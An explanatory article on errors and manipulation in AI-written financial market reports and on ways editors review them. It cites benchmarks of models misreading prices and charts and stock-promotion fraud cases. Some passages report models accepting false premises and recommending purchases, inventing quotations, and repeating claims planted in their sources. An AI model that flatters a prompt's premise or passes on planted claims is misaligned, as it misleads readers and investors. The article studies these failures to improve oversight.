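According to the copied author page, CoinDesk Analytics generates price reports "with the help of human reporters", and the editorial team edits all of its output before publication. In its *Ethics Policy*, published on its own site and last updated in December 2024, CoinDesk similarly promises to edit and fact-check AI content carefully and to give the AI its own byline. The same policy discloses that Bullish, which owns a cryptocurrency exchange, bought CoinDesk in November 2023, and states that Bullish is not involved in editorial decisions.

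CoinDesk (2023) published its detailed rules in an AI policy in April 2023 and has since revised it. The policy compares an AI tool to "an intern who can write really fast", who needs close supervision because interns are often unfamiliar with the subject. The writer and the editor must both check the facts, including quotations. They must also confirm that the AI's sources are reliable, run the text through plagiarism software and cite any external sources. The July 2025 version still described the uses for AI-written text as few and gave explanatory articles as the example.

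These rules suit a draft that relies on outside documents, but the price reports often cite an in-house model instead. In a July 2025 item about the Aptos token, which appears on a repost page titled *Filecoin Gains as Much as 9% as the Token Breaks Out* (2025), "CoinDesk Research's technical analysis model" put support at $4.57 and resistance at $5.03, with a target of $5.20. An editor can confirm that the model produced those figures. The same kind of check would have caught Bloomberg's wrong tariff date, but here it shows only that the draft copied the model correctly. Because the citation leads to the model and not to any evidence, an editor who wants to know whether the $4.57 level is meaningful has to learn how the model chooses its levels and look at the prices it used.

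Simple arithmetic on the copied headlines turns up several claims an editor might have wanted to check. In one CoinDesk headline, Bitcoin Cash rose 0.71% to $524.31, "Breaking Above $520 Resistance". A 0.71% rise to $524.31 implies a starting price of about $520.61, already above $520. The headline could still be right if the price dipped below $520 during the day and then recovered, but an editor would need hourly prices to know.

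In another story, ether fell 1.5% and broke support at $3,590, with a new trading range of about $3,565 to $3,589. The top of that range is one dollar below the broken support, which is a very small margin for judging whether support held or broke, given that ether had fallen by roughly $54.

A story about Chainlink reported that volume had confirmed a breakout above $16, but its headline described the breakout as faltering at $16.50. A reader could cite that story as correct whether the token rose or fell the next day. A summary about Stellar's token, which was trading near $0.30, mentioned a "possible" breakout with a target of $1.52, about five times the price. It gave no date, so the target can never be shown to be wrong.

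None of this shows how often CoinDesk's editors catch a bad signal. They may remove many before publication, and the full story may include details that the headline leaves out. CoinDesk's policies set out what editors must check but don't report what share of errors they catch or how many get published.

### How often models get market data wrong

The error rate depends heavily on what data the model receives. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a Mistral model stated ten share prices from memory. Its answers were off by 210% on average, and none came within 5% of the live price. For Alphabet and Amazon, it gave prices from before their stock splits. When the researchers supplied the live quotes, the same model reproduced all ten exactly. The test covered only ten prices, but the result suggests that a publisher with a working price feed should rarely see this error.

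Calculating a signal from the feed is harder than repeating a price. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta et al., 2026) tested models on historical questions about Nasdaq-100 companies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 against market data and company filings. On questions about trading signals, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 2.06 with no data and 2.41 with raw price histories. It averaged 4.44 with indicators that software had already calculated, and 4.77 with only the indicators relevant to the question. The scoring procedure differed somewhat between the first two figures and the last two, so the size of the increase is approximate. Still, most of the difficulty seems to be in the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do.

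They also report that when asked whether Nvidia's pullback in July 2025 was a buying opportunity, three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying, although the shares had not pulled back that month. A newsroom prompt such as "explain why the token fell today" also assumes a fall. If the price has since recovered, the model may explain a fall that has already reversed, and an editor who wrote the prompt is poorly placed to notice.

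Models do worse when they have to read prices from a picture. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,200 questions about candlestick charts, in which each bar shows the opening, closing, highest and lowest price for one period. It also introduces Fin-Thinker, a small model trained to answer by writing and running code. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

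| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fin-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a single feature, such as a price peak | 93.2% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| Matching dates across parts of a chart | 38.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Identifying patterns, such as moving-average crossovers | 32.6% | 21.1% | 47.8% |
| Combining several events | 1.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| All questions | 40.1% | 36.6% | 53.2% |

Price reports rely mostly on the tasks in the middle of the table. To write correctly that volume confirmed a breakout, a model has to find the breakout, look up that day's volume and compare it with earlier volume. Reporting the day's high is the one thing these models do well, so an editor who spot-checks that figure and finds it correct has not tested the other tasks.

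Zhang and colleagues separately counted answers that relied on an invented or contradicted fact about the chart. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 16.7%. This is probably conservative, because the AI judge didn't count plain miscalculations or cases where the evidence was unclear. Wrong answers given without an explanation couldn't count as hallucinations either. Market stories include long explanations, which give a model more chances to invent something.

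A correct answer can also rest on bad evidence. Fin-Thinker got 53.2% of the questions right, but only 43.1% were both right and properly supported by the chart. In roughly one in five correct answers, some of the required evidence was missing or came from the wrong place, such as another date, and an editor who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem.

These percentages don't translate directly into error rates for published reports. A publisher would normally give its model the data as numbers rather than pictures, the questions were deliberately varied and often hard, and models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may do better.

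In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) examined why models misread charts. In one part of the test, Wang made future prices independent of the chart, so the right answer was always a 50% chance of a rise. Every model still gave a higher chance of a rise after prices had been rising. GPT-5.3's estimates differed by 13 percentage points between the charts with the strongest and weakest past trends.

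Wang then made pairs of charts that differed only in the signal. For instance, lowering the last closing price and the last volume bar turned a confirmed breakout into a failed one. A model that understood the signal should have changed its forecast to match. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and a version of Claude Sonnet, scored between 43% and 47%, where guessing would score 50%. When they changed their forecasts, only 36% to 46% of the changes were in the direction that chart-reading rules imply. A model that Wang trained for the task scored 91%, so the charts contained enough information.

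The commercial models did particularly badly on failed breakouts with low volume, where the price ends on a rise but the rules call for a fall. They mostly followed the direction of the last move. A model that does this is liable to write "breakout" whenever a price has just gone up, and an editor who glances at the chart will see the rise and agree.

### Correct signals that predict nothing

An editor who replaces the false RSI of 74 with 61.5 has corrected a statement about past prices. Checking the data feed can't establish whether an RSI of 61.5 predicts tomorrow's price, so an editor can approve a signal with no predictive value even when every number is right.

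The evidence that such signals predict prices is mixed. Ntale notes that academic research has challenged the predictive power of individual indicators, although traders have relied on them for decades. Agrawal and colleagues are more favorable, citing Lo, Mamaysky and Wang (2000), among others, for the view that signals computed from past prices and volumes capture momentum, volatility and changes of trend. But a signal that accurately describes past momentum may not predict future prices.

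*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), written from a hedge fund's perspective, argues that the predictive information in most indicators is in how they change, such as their slopes and crossovers, rather than in their values. If so, a sentence reporting that the RSI "stands at 61.5" omits the information most likely to matter. The review also criticizes researchers for choosing indicator settings ad hoc. A writer who can choose among many settings once the prices are known will usually find one that appears to have worked.

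AI models that read price charts directly have not forecast much better than chance. In *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models daily and weekly charts of large Chinese companies and asked them to predict the return over the next 30 trading days. The models got the direction right between 49.4% and 53.5% of the time.

The models look even weaker when compared with always predicting a fall. Five of them forecast the same 4,775 cases, and always predicting a fall would have been right in 52.0% of them. Only one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat that, with 52.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 53.5%, on a smaller set where always predicting a fall would have scored 50.2%. But its 3,272 forecasts covered about 300 companies on only about 11 dates. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so a few lucky dates could account for the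 difference.

The results from Hu and colleagues give a publisher reason to doubt a model's forecast from a chart, even if the model has read the chart correctly. They don't show that every technical rule is worthless, because the study tested the models' reading of charts.

Editors can't easily learn from experience which signals work. Suppose an editor tallies 100 independent forecasts based on a signal with no predictive value. Chance alone would usually make between 40 and 60 right, and an editor who saw 58 come true might reasonably think the signal was useful. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points would take roughly 1,070 forecasts, about a year's worth at three a day. The forecasts would also have to be specific enough to score, and a report that names support below the price and resistance above it is often too vague for that.

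The Reuters column on bitcoin, for example, gave $75,001 as the next target if the price fell and $84,800 as a target if it climbed above its 30-day average of $81,319. One of those levels was likely to look relevant whichever way bitcoin went. Reuters made each target conditional and told readers that technical analysis "does not guarantee the outcome". If a language model summarized the column as "bitcoin heads for $75,001", an editor comparing the two texts would find the number correct, even though the summary had wrongly dropped the condition.

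## Claims that serve market manipulation

A technical signal that predicts nothing can still move a price if enough readers act on it, so anyone who owns the stock or token may want it published. The errors at CNET, Bloomberg and the Motley Fool were apparently accidents, but a promoter can study a site's guidelines, see which articles it accepts, and rewrite a draft until it passes review.

A draft can serve market manipulation without making any false statement about the company. On March 21, 2012, the writer Brian Nichols published two articles about the drug developer Galena Biopharma on Seeking Alpha, a site that carries investors' own analyses. One praised a new patent, and the other described him as content to hold the shares for larger gains over the next few months. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) later sued Nichols, alleging that he bought 1,000 Galena shares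 the day the articles appeared and sold 990 the next day, for a profit of about $1,000.

Both articles disclosed that Nichols owned shares. An editor could have confirmed the patent and the holding and found nothing to correct. The misleading part was the writer's stated intention, which only trading records could expose, and only after publication.

### Paid articles on investment sites

The strongest evidence on planted claims predates generative AI. In April 2017 the SEC announced cases against 27 people and companies over articles that looked like independent analysis but were secretly paid promotion. It had found more than 450 problem articles (Stempel, *SEC targets fake stock news on financial websites*, 2017). More than 250 included a false statement that the writer had not been paid (SEC, *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors*, 2017).

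In its complaint, the SEC alleged that the promotion firm Lidingo Holdings and an affiliate placed more than 400 articles and blog entries for 11 companies between 2011 and 2014. It also alleged that Lidingo paid Nichols and other writers and made up authors. "The Swiss Trader" supposedly had an MBA and a physics degree, and "Amy Baldwin" supposedly worked for one of the 20 largest US companies. A court entered final judgments against Nichols and Lidingo's two managers in January 2020, and they neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC (2020).

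Benzinga said it did not edit contributed stories, while Seeking Alpha said it edited submissions and banned promotional content, according to Mic. From June 2012 Seeking Alpha also banned paid articles and made writers tick a box to say whether anyone had paid them. At least 200 of the articles that Lidingo and its affiliate placed there falsely denied payment. In October 2012 the site gave feedback on a draft that discussed Galena. Lidingo had the draft revised, and it appeared the same day under an invented name. The feedback may well have made the promotion more convincing.

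In September 2013 Seeking Alpha told one writer it had information that he was taking money for articles. Lidingo's owner, Kamilla Bjorlin, told him that several writers had received the same message, that the site was "simply fishing", and that he should carry on. Earlier that year a reader had pointed out that five bylines sounded alike. Nichols suggested opening two new accounts, building up their credibility, and then using them for clients' stocks.

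According to Financial Advisor, Seeking Alpha managing editor Mike Taylor defended the site's policies as "a strong deterrent", in part because the site kept a record of every author's denial of being paid. The rule had some effect, since several writers told Lidingo they would have to disclose the payment and the firm decided not to use them. But that left Lidingo with the writers who were willing to lie. The recorded denials are more useful to prosecutors afterward than to editors deciding whether to publish.

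Seeking Alpha's editors scored articles on how convincing, actionable and well presented they were, and the paid articles scored as well as the real ones. Advisor Perspectives (2018) reports this finding from an early version of a study by Jonathan Clarke and three colleagues. The published version, *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, concludes that the editors had "only modest ability" to detect the paid articles and finds no evidence that readers who commented could detect them.

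The editors rated how convincing the articles were and weren't asked whether someone had paid for them, so the scores don't measure how often editors catch paid articles. The studies also don't report how many paid articles the editors turned away. The SEC charged none of the websites, and its complaint did not state that they knew about the payments.

### What the paid articles did to prices

*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) examines 171 paid articles by 20 authors about 47 companies listed on US exchanges. The articles were identified through undercover work and an SEC investigation, not by close reading. Rick Pearson, a regular Seeking Alpha contributor, went undercover after a public relations firm offered him money to promote stocks without disclosing it. He collected evidence on other authors and gave it to the SEC. Pearson supplied 111 of the articles, and the SEC's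 own investigation added the other 60.

Kogan and his co-authors call an article fake if its author took undisclosed money and meant to deceive, even if its claims turned out to be nearly right. In their example, an author predicts a 1% rise in earnings when the evidence points to a fall, and earnings then rise 0.5% because of unexpected good news. They compared the paid articles with 334 others by the same 20 authors that showed no sign of payment, which reduces the chance that differences between writers explain the results.

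Over the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose by over 50% more for the paid articles than for the unpaid ones. Among the smallest companies, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then fell over a year to 2.5% below where they started. On those averages, someone who bought at the peak would have lost nearly 10%. Large companies' prices did not move.

The articles may not have caused all of the 8%. The small companies also tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time, so the whole campaign may have moved the price. Roadzen's fall after the Motley Fool's article is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

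Clarke and his colleagues reached a different conclusion about prices. In their data, trading volume rose less after paid articles than after legitimate ones, and investors discounted the paid articles' claims. The two teams used different samples and comparison articles, which may explain the disagreement. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) still found, in the later version of their study, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, that the fraudulent articles raised prices and trading by individual investors. Paid articles can plausibly move the shares of very small companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

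After the SEC revealed its investigation into the fraud, individual investors traded less on all news from these platforms, including legitimate news. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%.

### Looking for promotion in the text

Kogan and colleagues also tested whether software could recognize the paid articles from their wording. They used an existing program that looks for linguistic signs of deception, such as shorter sentences and fewer uses of "I". With a deliberately strict cutoff, it flagged 18 of the 505 articles. Of those, 17 were paid, but the program missed the other 154 paid articles.

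The program caught about 10% of the paid articles and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. Removing the flagged articles would have reduced the share of paid articles from 34% to 32%. If only 3% of 1,000 submissions were paid promotions, the same rates would produce about three correct flags, three false alarms and 27 missed promotions. These rates may be optimistic, because the researchers set the program's thresholds using the same articles they tested it on.

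*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* reports a more positive result, that machine learning can identify the paid articles from their language. But both studies examined promotions written by people. AI-written market reports rarely use "I", whether or not they are paid promotions, so a detector that relies on such word choices might flag honest AI-written reports or stop working altogether.

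Language models also make promotion cheaper. Lidingo paid Nichols at least $200,000 for at least 115 articles, or roughly $1,700 each. A model can draft a similar article for almost nothing. But part of that money bought an established byline, which promoters would still need.

### Finance writers nobody could verify

Waugh (2026), in *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities*, reported in May on four writers who had published more than 1,000 articles in more than 30 outlets, including Forbes, Investing.com and VentureBeat. They mostly covered cryptocurrency. None responded to Press Gazette's requests for proof of identity, and no outlet had been able to verify who they were.

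Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the same investigation in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*. The term "AI-generated" in the title fits some of the profile pictures better than the articles. Detection software rated two of the writers' pictures as fully AI-generated, but much of the writing dates from the boom in new crypto tokens between 2016 and 2019, before chatbots could write a publishable article.

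Several of the writers had praised tokens issued by clients of MarketAcross, an Israeli public relations firm. One of them, Joe Liebkind, wrote two articles promoting Gladius, a startup that had hired MarketAcross to "facilitate investor interest". Gladius raised $12.7 million and collapsed, and its investors lost their money. MarketAcross's managing partner, Itai Elizur, said that the firm employs no journalists and that its staff do not operate the profiles. He also said the firm was suing two former employees, and asked Press Gazette to consider their motives if they were the source of the information. The people who wrote under the four names remain unidentified.

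Some editors had noticed warning signs. One regularly exchanged emails with the writer known as Reuben Jackson but never got him on a video call. The editor found Jackson "mysterious" and wondered whether he had an employer who didn't allow freelance work. Investopedia appears to have rewritten one of Liebkind's articles to tone down its promotion of a coin. If so, an editor noticed the promotion but treated it as a problem of tone, which made the article seem more neutral without revealing who was behind it. Investopedia removed all of Liebkind's articles after Press Gazette contacted it.

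Press Gazette reported on four more unverifiable writers in September. One of them, Sadie Ann Williamson, claimed to have worked for the accounting firm Deloitte in Sydney and Auckland and to have coached at an Auckland rugby club. Neither Deloitte nor the club had any record of her, according to PPC Land (2026). Hacker Noon and Information Age then removed articles by these writers, as Roush (2026) also reports in *Tech publications removing content from fake authors*. An editor could have checked with Deloitte and the club before publishing the first article.

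Editors catch some invented writers, as a case from outside finance shows. A freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard pitched the editor Jacob Furedi a story about a mining town that does not exist. He asked to see the public records requests behind the story, and her reply ignored the question, according to Press Gazette. Wired and Business Insider had already published articles under her name.

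### Paid press releases

A promoter can also pay for a press release instead of using a writer. In February 2026 Chainstory, the PR firm that counted AI labels on crypto sites, published a study of the services that distribute crypto press releases. The firm reported that many releases promoted high-risk or scam-like projects and many of the services guaranteed coverage on some news sites.

Tani (2026) reports in *Crypto news sites take down posts critical of crypto PR* that Investing.com and Crypto Potato covered the study and then removed their articles without explaining why. A person familiar with the decisions told Tani that at least one executive from a company in the study had asked several outlets to take their articles down, arguing that the data were faulty and biased. Chainstory also sells publicity, but the removals are troubling even if its figures are wrong, because a company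 with a stake in the study may have influenced what readers could see.

Guaranteed placement also undermines a common editorial check. An editor who finds a claim on five sites may think five newsrooms have confirmed it, when all five have printed the same paid release.

Some press releases are forged. In 2021, a fake release announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin, and litecoin's price rose 33% before Walmart denied the claim, according to Fortune (2023). Many publications, including mainstream ones, had repeated it.

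### When there is no time to check

Promoters seem to publish when their claims are hard to check. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) examined Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. Articles that looked deceptive were most common on the day before a company announced its earnings, and their number returned to normal within two days of the announcement. Other articles were most common the day after. The labels are uncertain because they rely on a classification method from Kogan and his co-authors, but the difference in timing is what one would expect if writers were avoiding contradiction. An editor reviewing an article the day before earnings can't yet check its revenue claims against the company's release.

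Moss also found that these authors "choose firms that are hard to understand" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Promoters can also profit from falling prices. In 2018 an article under the pseudonym Rota Fortunae alleged that Farmland Partners, a US company, may have invented much of its 2017 earnings. The shares fell by about 40%. According to Liu and Moss, the author and others had bet on a fall before the article appeared. Farmland Partners sued and eventually won, but the author stayed anonymous for almost two years of the court proceedings.

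In the next two cases, newsrooms published easily checked claims before checking them. Nobody has shown that AI wrote either headline or that a trader planted it.

On October 16, 2023, the crypto news site Cointelegraph posted on X that the SEC had approved a bitcoin fund from BlackRock. Its source was an unconfirmed screenshot from another X user, who claimed it came from a Bloomberg Terminal. An employee broke the site's rules by posting the news before an editor had confirmed it. Bitcoin briefly rose to about $30,000, then dropped back to $28,000 after BlackRock denied the report, according to Quartz. The swing wiped out up to $100 million in trading positions, mostly bets on a lower price, according to Blockworks' *A letter to crypto media* (2023).

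Eleanor Terrett, a Fox Business reporter, got the denial by asking BlackRock. Cointelegraph first added "reportedly" to its post, which didn't show readers where the claim came from, and then deleted the post. Its editor-in-chief, Kristina Lucrezia Cornèr, blamed "constant pressure to be the first with every news".

On April 7, 2025, posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. Asked about a pause on Fox News that morning, Hassett had said only that the president would decide. CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. US share prices jumped within minutes and fell back after the White House called the report fake news. CNBC acknowledged that it had aired unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew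 its story.

An editor looking for a second source that morning could have found reports from both CNBC and Reuters, but they were not independent, so they counted as only one source. Checking the interview itself would have settled what Hassett had said.

Checking whether the claims were plausible would not have helped, because both soon came close to being true. The SEC approved BlackRock's bitcoin fund in January 2024, and Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for most countries, but not China, two days after the false headline.

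Even an official record can mislead. In November 2023, someone filed false paperwork with Delaware's corporate registry to suggest that BlackRock was planning a fund for the token XRP. The token's price rose, then lost its gains almost immediately once the filing was exposed.

### Planted claims in a model's sources

Promoters can also plant claims in the material a model drafts from. Tani writes that language models increasingly draw on downmarket finance sites that mix press releases with AI analysis, but does not measure the trend.

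Most available tests of whether models repeat planted claims concern politics. In early 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard worded some questions to elicit the false version, and current models may do better. Comparable tests with stock or token promotions are scarce, so the rate for market commentary is unknown.

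An AI digest was still using the Motley Fool's wrong revenue estimate for Roadzen nine months after the correction. That error was probably an accident, but a planted figure could spread the same way.

Summarizing can make a planted claim harder to recognize. A press release identifies the company that issued it, so a cautious reader can discount its claims. If the model turns "the company expects its token to gain wide use" into "the token is gaining wide use", the draft presents the company's expectation as the publisher's own finding. An editor who doesn't see the release has no sign that the claim came from the company, and one who does see it may still approve the sentence out of automation bias.

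### Checks on the author, the money and the source

Most of the checks that would have caught the errors at CNET, Bloomberg and the Motley Fool don't help reviewers catch manipulation. A promoter's figures may match the source, the arithmetic may be right and the prose may be original. An AI label doesn't help either, because it doesn't show readers who paid for the claim.

The useful checks concern the people behind the claim, and each has a weakness.

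| Check | Case where it could have helped | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the author's identity with a claimed employer | Sadie Ann Williamson | A real person can also take undisclosed money |
| Ask about holdings and planned trades | Nichols and Galena | The author can lie, and only trading records would show it |
| Ask who paid for the article or release | Lidingo's articles | Writers falsely denied payment |
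| Ask someone with direct knowledge | BlackRock's bitcoin fund | That person may share the promoter's interest |

An editor who called Galena to confirm Bjorlin's article would have been asking the people who paid for it. In November 2012, according to the SEC, Bjorlin sent Galena's chief executive a draft about the company and invited him to add anything he wanted. BlackRock was a better source on its own fund because it had no reason to deny a genuine approval.

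A publisher can make lying riskier by requiring authors to verify their legal names and sign a statement of their payments and holdings. It could also bar authors from trading a stock for some days after they write about it, which would have made Nichols's next-day sale a clear breach. The publisher's staff need the same rules, because an editor who chooses which token a model writes about can profit from that choice.

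AI bylines also complicate disclosure. A model owns no shares and receives no fees, so a publisher could truthfully say that the "author" has no financial interest, even if the draft relies entirely on a release from someone selling the token. A useful disclosure has to cover whoever supplied the claim.

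## Which ways of reviewing catch more

An editor can find out who paid for an article only by asking people. Most other errors show up when someone compares the draft with its source, but the comparison is slow and easy to skip. Newsrooms and researchers have tried to make it quicker or harder to skip, or to give part of it to software. Few tests of these methods involved financial text or financial editors.

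### Reviewers who know the source

Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, publishes 15 to 20 of its reporters' own stories a day and does not currently let AI write them. AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter checks it before an editor does. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives the development editor's estimates of the time involved. Checking takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

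The development editor also guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the most important point. Hallucinations occur "almost never", and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

Trattner says that these are estimates and that nobody had a measured figure. He also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund his research center at the University of Bergen, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper that he also asked about its checks.

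The one-in-ten figure counts only the faults that somebody noticed. If reporters fixed one in ten summaries but caught only half of the faulty ones, one in five would be faulty. The time saved is also uncertain. The two checks together take up to about four minutes, as long as writing the summary by hand, although an editor would probably look at a handwritten summary too.

Trattner attributes the low cost to having reporters check summaries of their own stories. Reporters already know what their story says, so they can also notice what a summary leaves out. Bloomberg's summaries are the financial product closest to this arrangement, and the reporter who wrote the story on car tariffs would probably have spotted the wrong date at once. But when a model writes an earnings story from a company's release, no reporter has read the release, so the publisher has to pay someone to read it if it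 wants a reviewer who knows the source.

Knowing the subject is a weaker protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the system, and a run of sound drafts would build an editor's trust in a similar way. Twenty years of covering markets would probably also protect an editor only partly.

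### Links from each claim to its source

Drafting software can attach the source passage to each figure or quotation. This saves the reviewer from searching for the passage, but the reviewer still has to check it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one of an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

Warren and her colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict on a claim and asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

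*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how evidence affects reviewers' accuracy. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had online workers judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker had already searched the web, collected quotations, and produced a verdict on each sentence. The researchers showed different groups different parts of the checker's output, and focused on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest.

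People without help judged 69.3% of those sentences correctly, and people who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly. People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were not significantly more accurate overall than people without help. They were right 84% to 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than people without help when the checker was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

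Quotations no longer made a significant difference once workers had practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool judged 82.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing these workers the checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. A publisher that introduces source links would have to keep measuring whether they help.

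The form of the link also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. An editor can check a claim in seconds when the relevant sentence from page 47 of a 90-page filing appears next to it, but a link to the filing's first page saves little effort.

Links don't show whether a source is honest, so a draft based on a promoter's press release would pass with every claim properly linked. They also don't reveal facts the draft omits. To help find omissions, software could list the paragraphs of a source release that no sentence in the draft links to. For the manufacturer's earnings story, that list would include the cut forecast, though probably along with a lot of boilerplate.

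### Automatic recomputation

Software can redo the arithmetic in every draft, and it costs almost nothing to run once built. For the manufacturer's story, it would take $412 million and $389 million from the release and calculate growth of 5.9%. It needs a tolerance for rounding, or it would wrongly flag the draft's "6%". It also has to store the period each figure belongs to, or it would miss the model's mistaken "from the previous quarter". It can recompute moving averages and the RSI the same way if the publisher has fixed the definitions and the price source.

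Software catches arithmetic errors more reliably than people do. Most readers of the heart study missed an incorrect difference in a table, though subtracting one number from the other would have exposed it.

Fjell-Ljom's editors also now prefer fixed rules and checks to generative AI for any task that such rules can handle, because of mistakes in their own trials. In Vold (2026), *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, two of the newspaper's editors describe trying AI on more than a hundred stories since January. The models mixed up dates and sums, missed important context and stated conclusions more confidently than the sources did. The editors give no error rates from before or after the change in approach.

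Recomputing the figures would have missed the best-known errors in AI financial copy. CNET's $10,300 was the correct result of the formula, and the Motley Fool's claim that Roadzen missed estimates by 48.7% was calculated correctly from a false estimate of $21.26 million. A rule that stops any story in which analysts supposedly expected revenue to double would have caught the Motley Fool error. It would also stop correct stories about companies that are growing that fast, so an editor would have to check each stopped story.

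### AI checkers

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day and uses a model to propose their headlines, search keywords and similar details. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist reviews them, and in some newsrooms an editor reviews them too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner.

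The second model rejects one in six attempts, but we can't infer much from that rate about how many errors it catches. A program that rejected one in six attempts at random would have the same rejection rate. To measure the catch rate, someone would have to check a sample of both the rejected and the accepted attempts.

At Fjell-Ljom, the model repeatedly put quotations into its summary of a set of minutes that contained none. Their content wasn't directly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Vold reports that adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. For written sources, a plain text search would be stricter, since it can block any quotation whose exact words don't appear in the source, but it would also wrongly flag translated or shortened quotations.

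The best measurements of AI checkers come from tests on scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The models caught nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting information such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The table shows five of the eleven systems in his main comparison.

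| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | $0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.030 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $8.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.001 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The best system caught a far larger share than the human reviewers in the BMJ tests, who found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The comparison is rough because the tests used different papers and errors, and Litvak's were made difficult for models. Litvak ran his tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

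Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use such a system on a news desk. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors in each. The other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, or they may have been wrong. Either way, an editor would have to read them all to find the planted errors. The cost of four cents per error leaves out the editor's time. He also used a language model to decide which comments matched a planted error, and only spot-checked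 the results.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, offer some evidence on false alarms. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could make up to five per paper. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model. The figure was 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst.

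About one in six AI criticisms was mistaken. The correct ones tended to be about more important matters than the best human reviewer's. About a quarter of all AI criticisms raised a point that no human had made, and 82% of those were correct. Because the study didn't use planted errors, it can't show what share of the faults any reviewer found. It does suggest that an AI checker can add to a human review if someone who knows the subject judges the AI's criticisms.

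Some publishers leave the final check to AI. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes the Italian site Redazione Zero, where AI agents select and write the news and separate AI verifiers can block an article. The site's publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and accepts responsibility for the output, but doesn't review or approve stories. The site bans crime and court reporting and restricts health coverage, which limits the harm a missed error could do. Kahn gives no figures on what the verifiers catch.

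### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each catch a share d of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − d)²

With d at 60%, each reviewer misses 40% of errors. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. A third reviewer would raise this to 93.6%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer finds 60, the second adds 24 and the third adds about 10, though each works the same number of hours.

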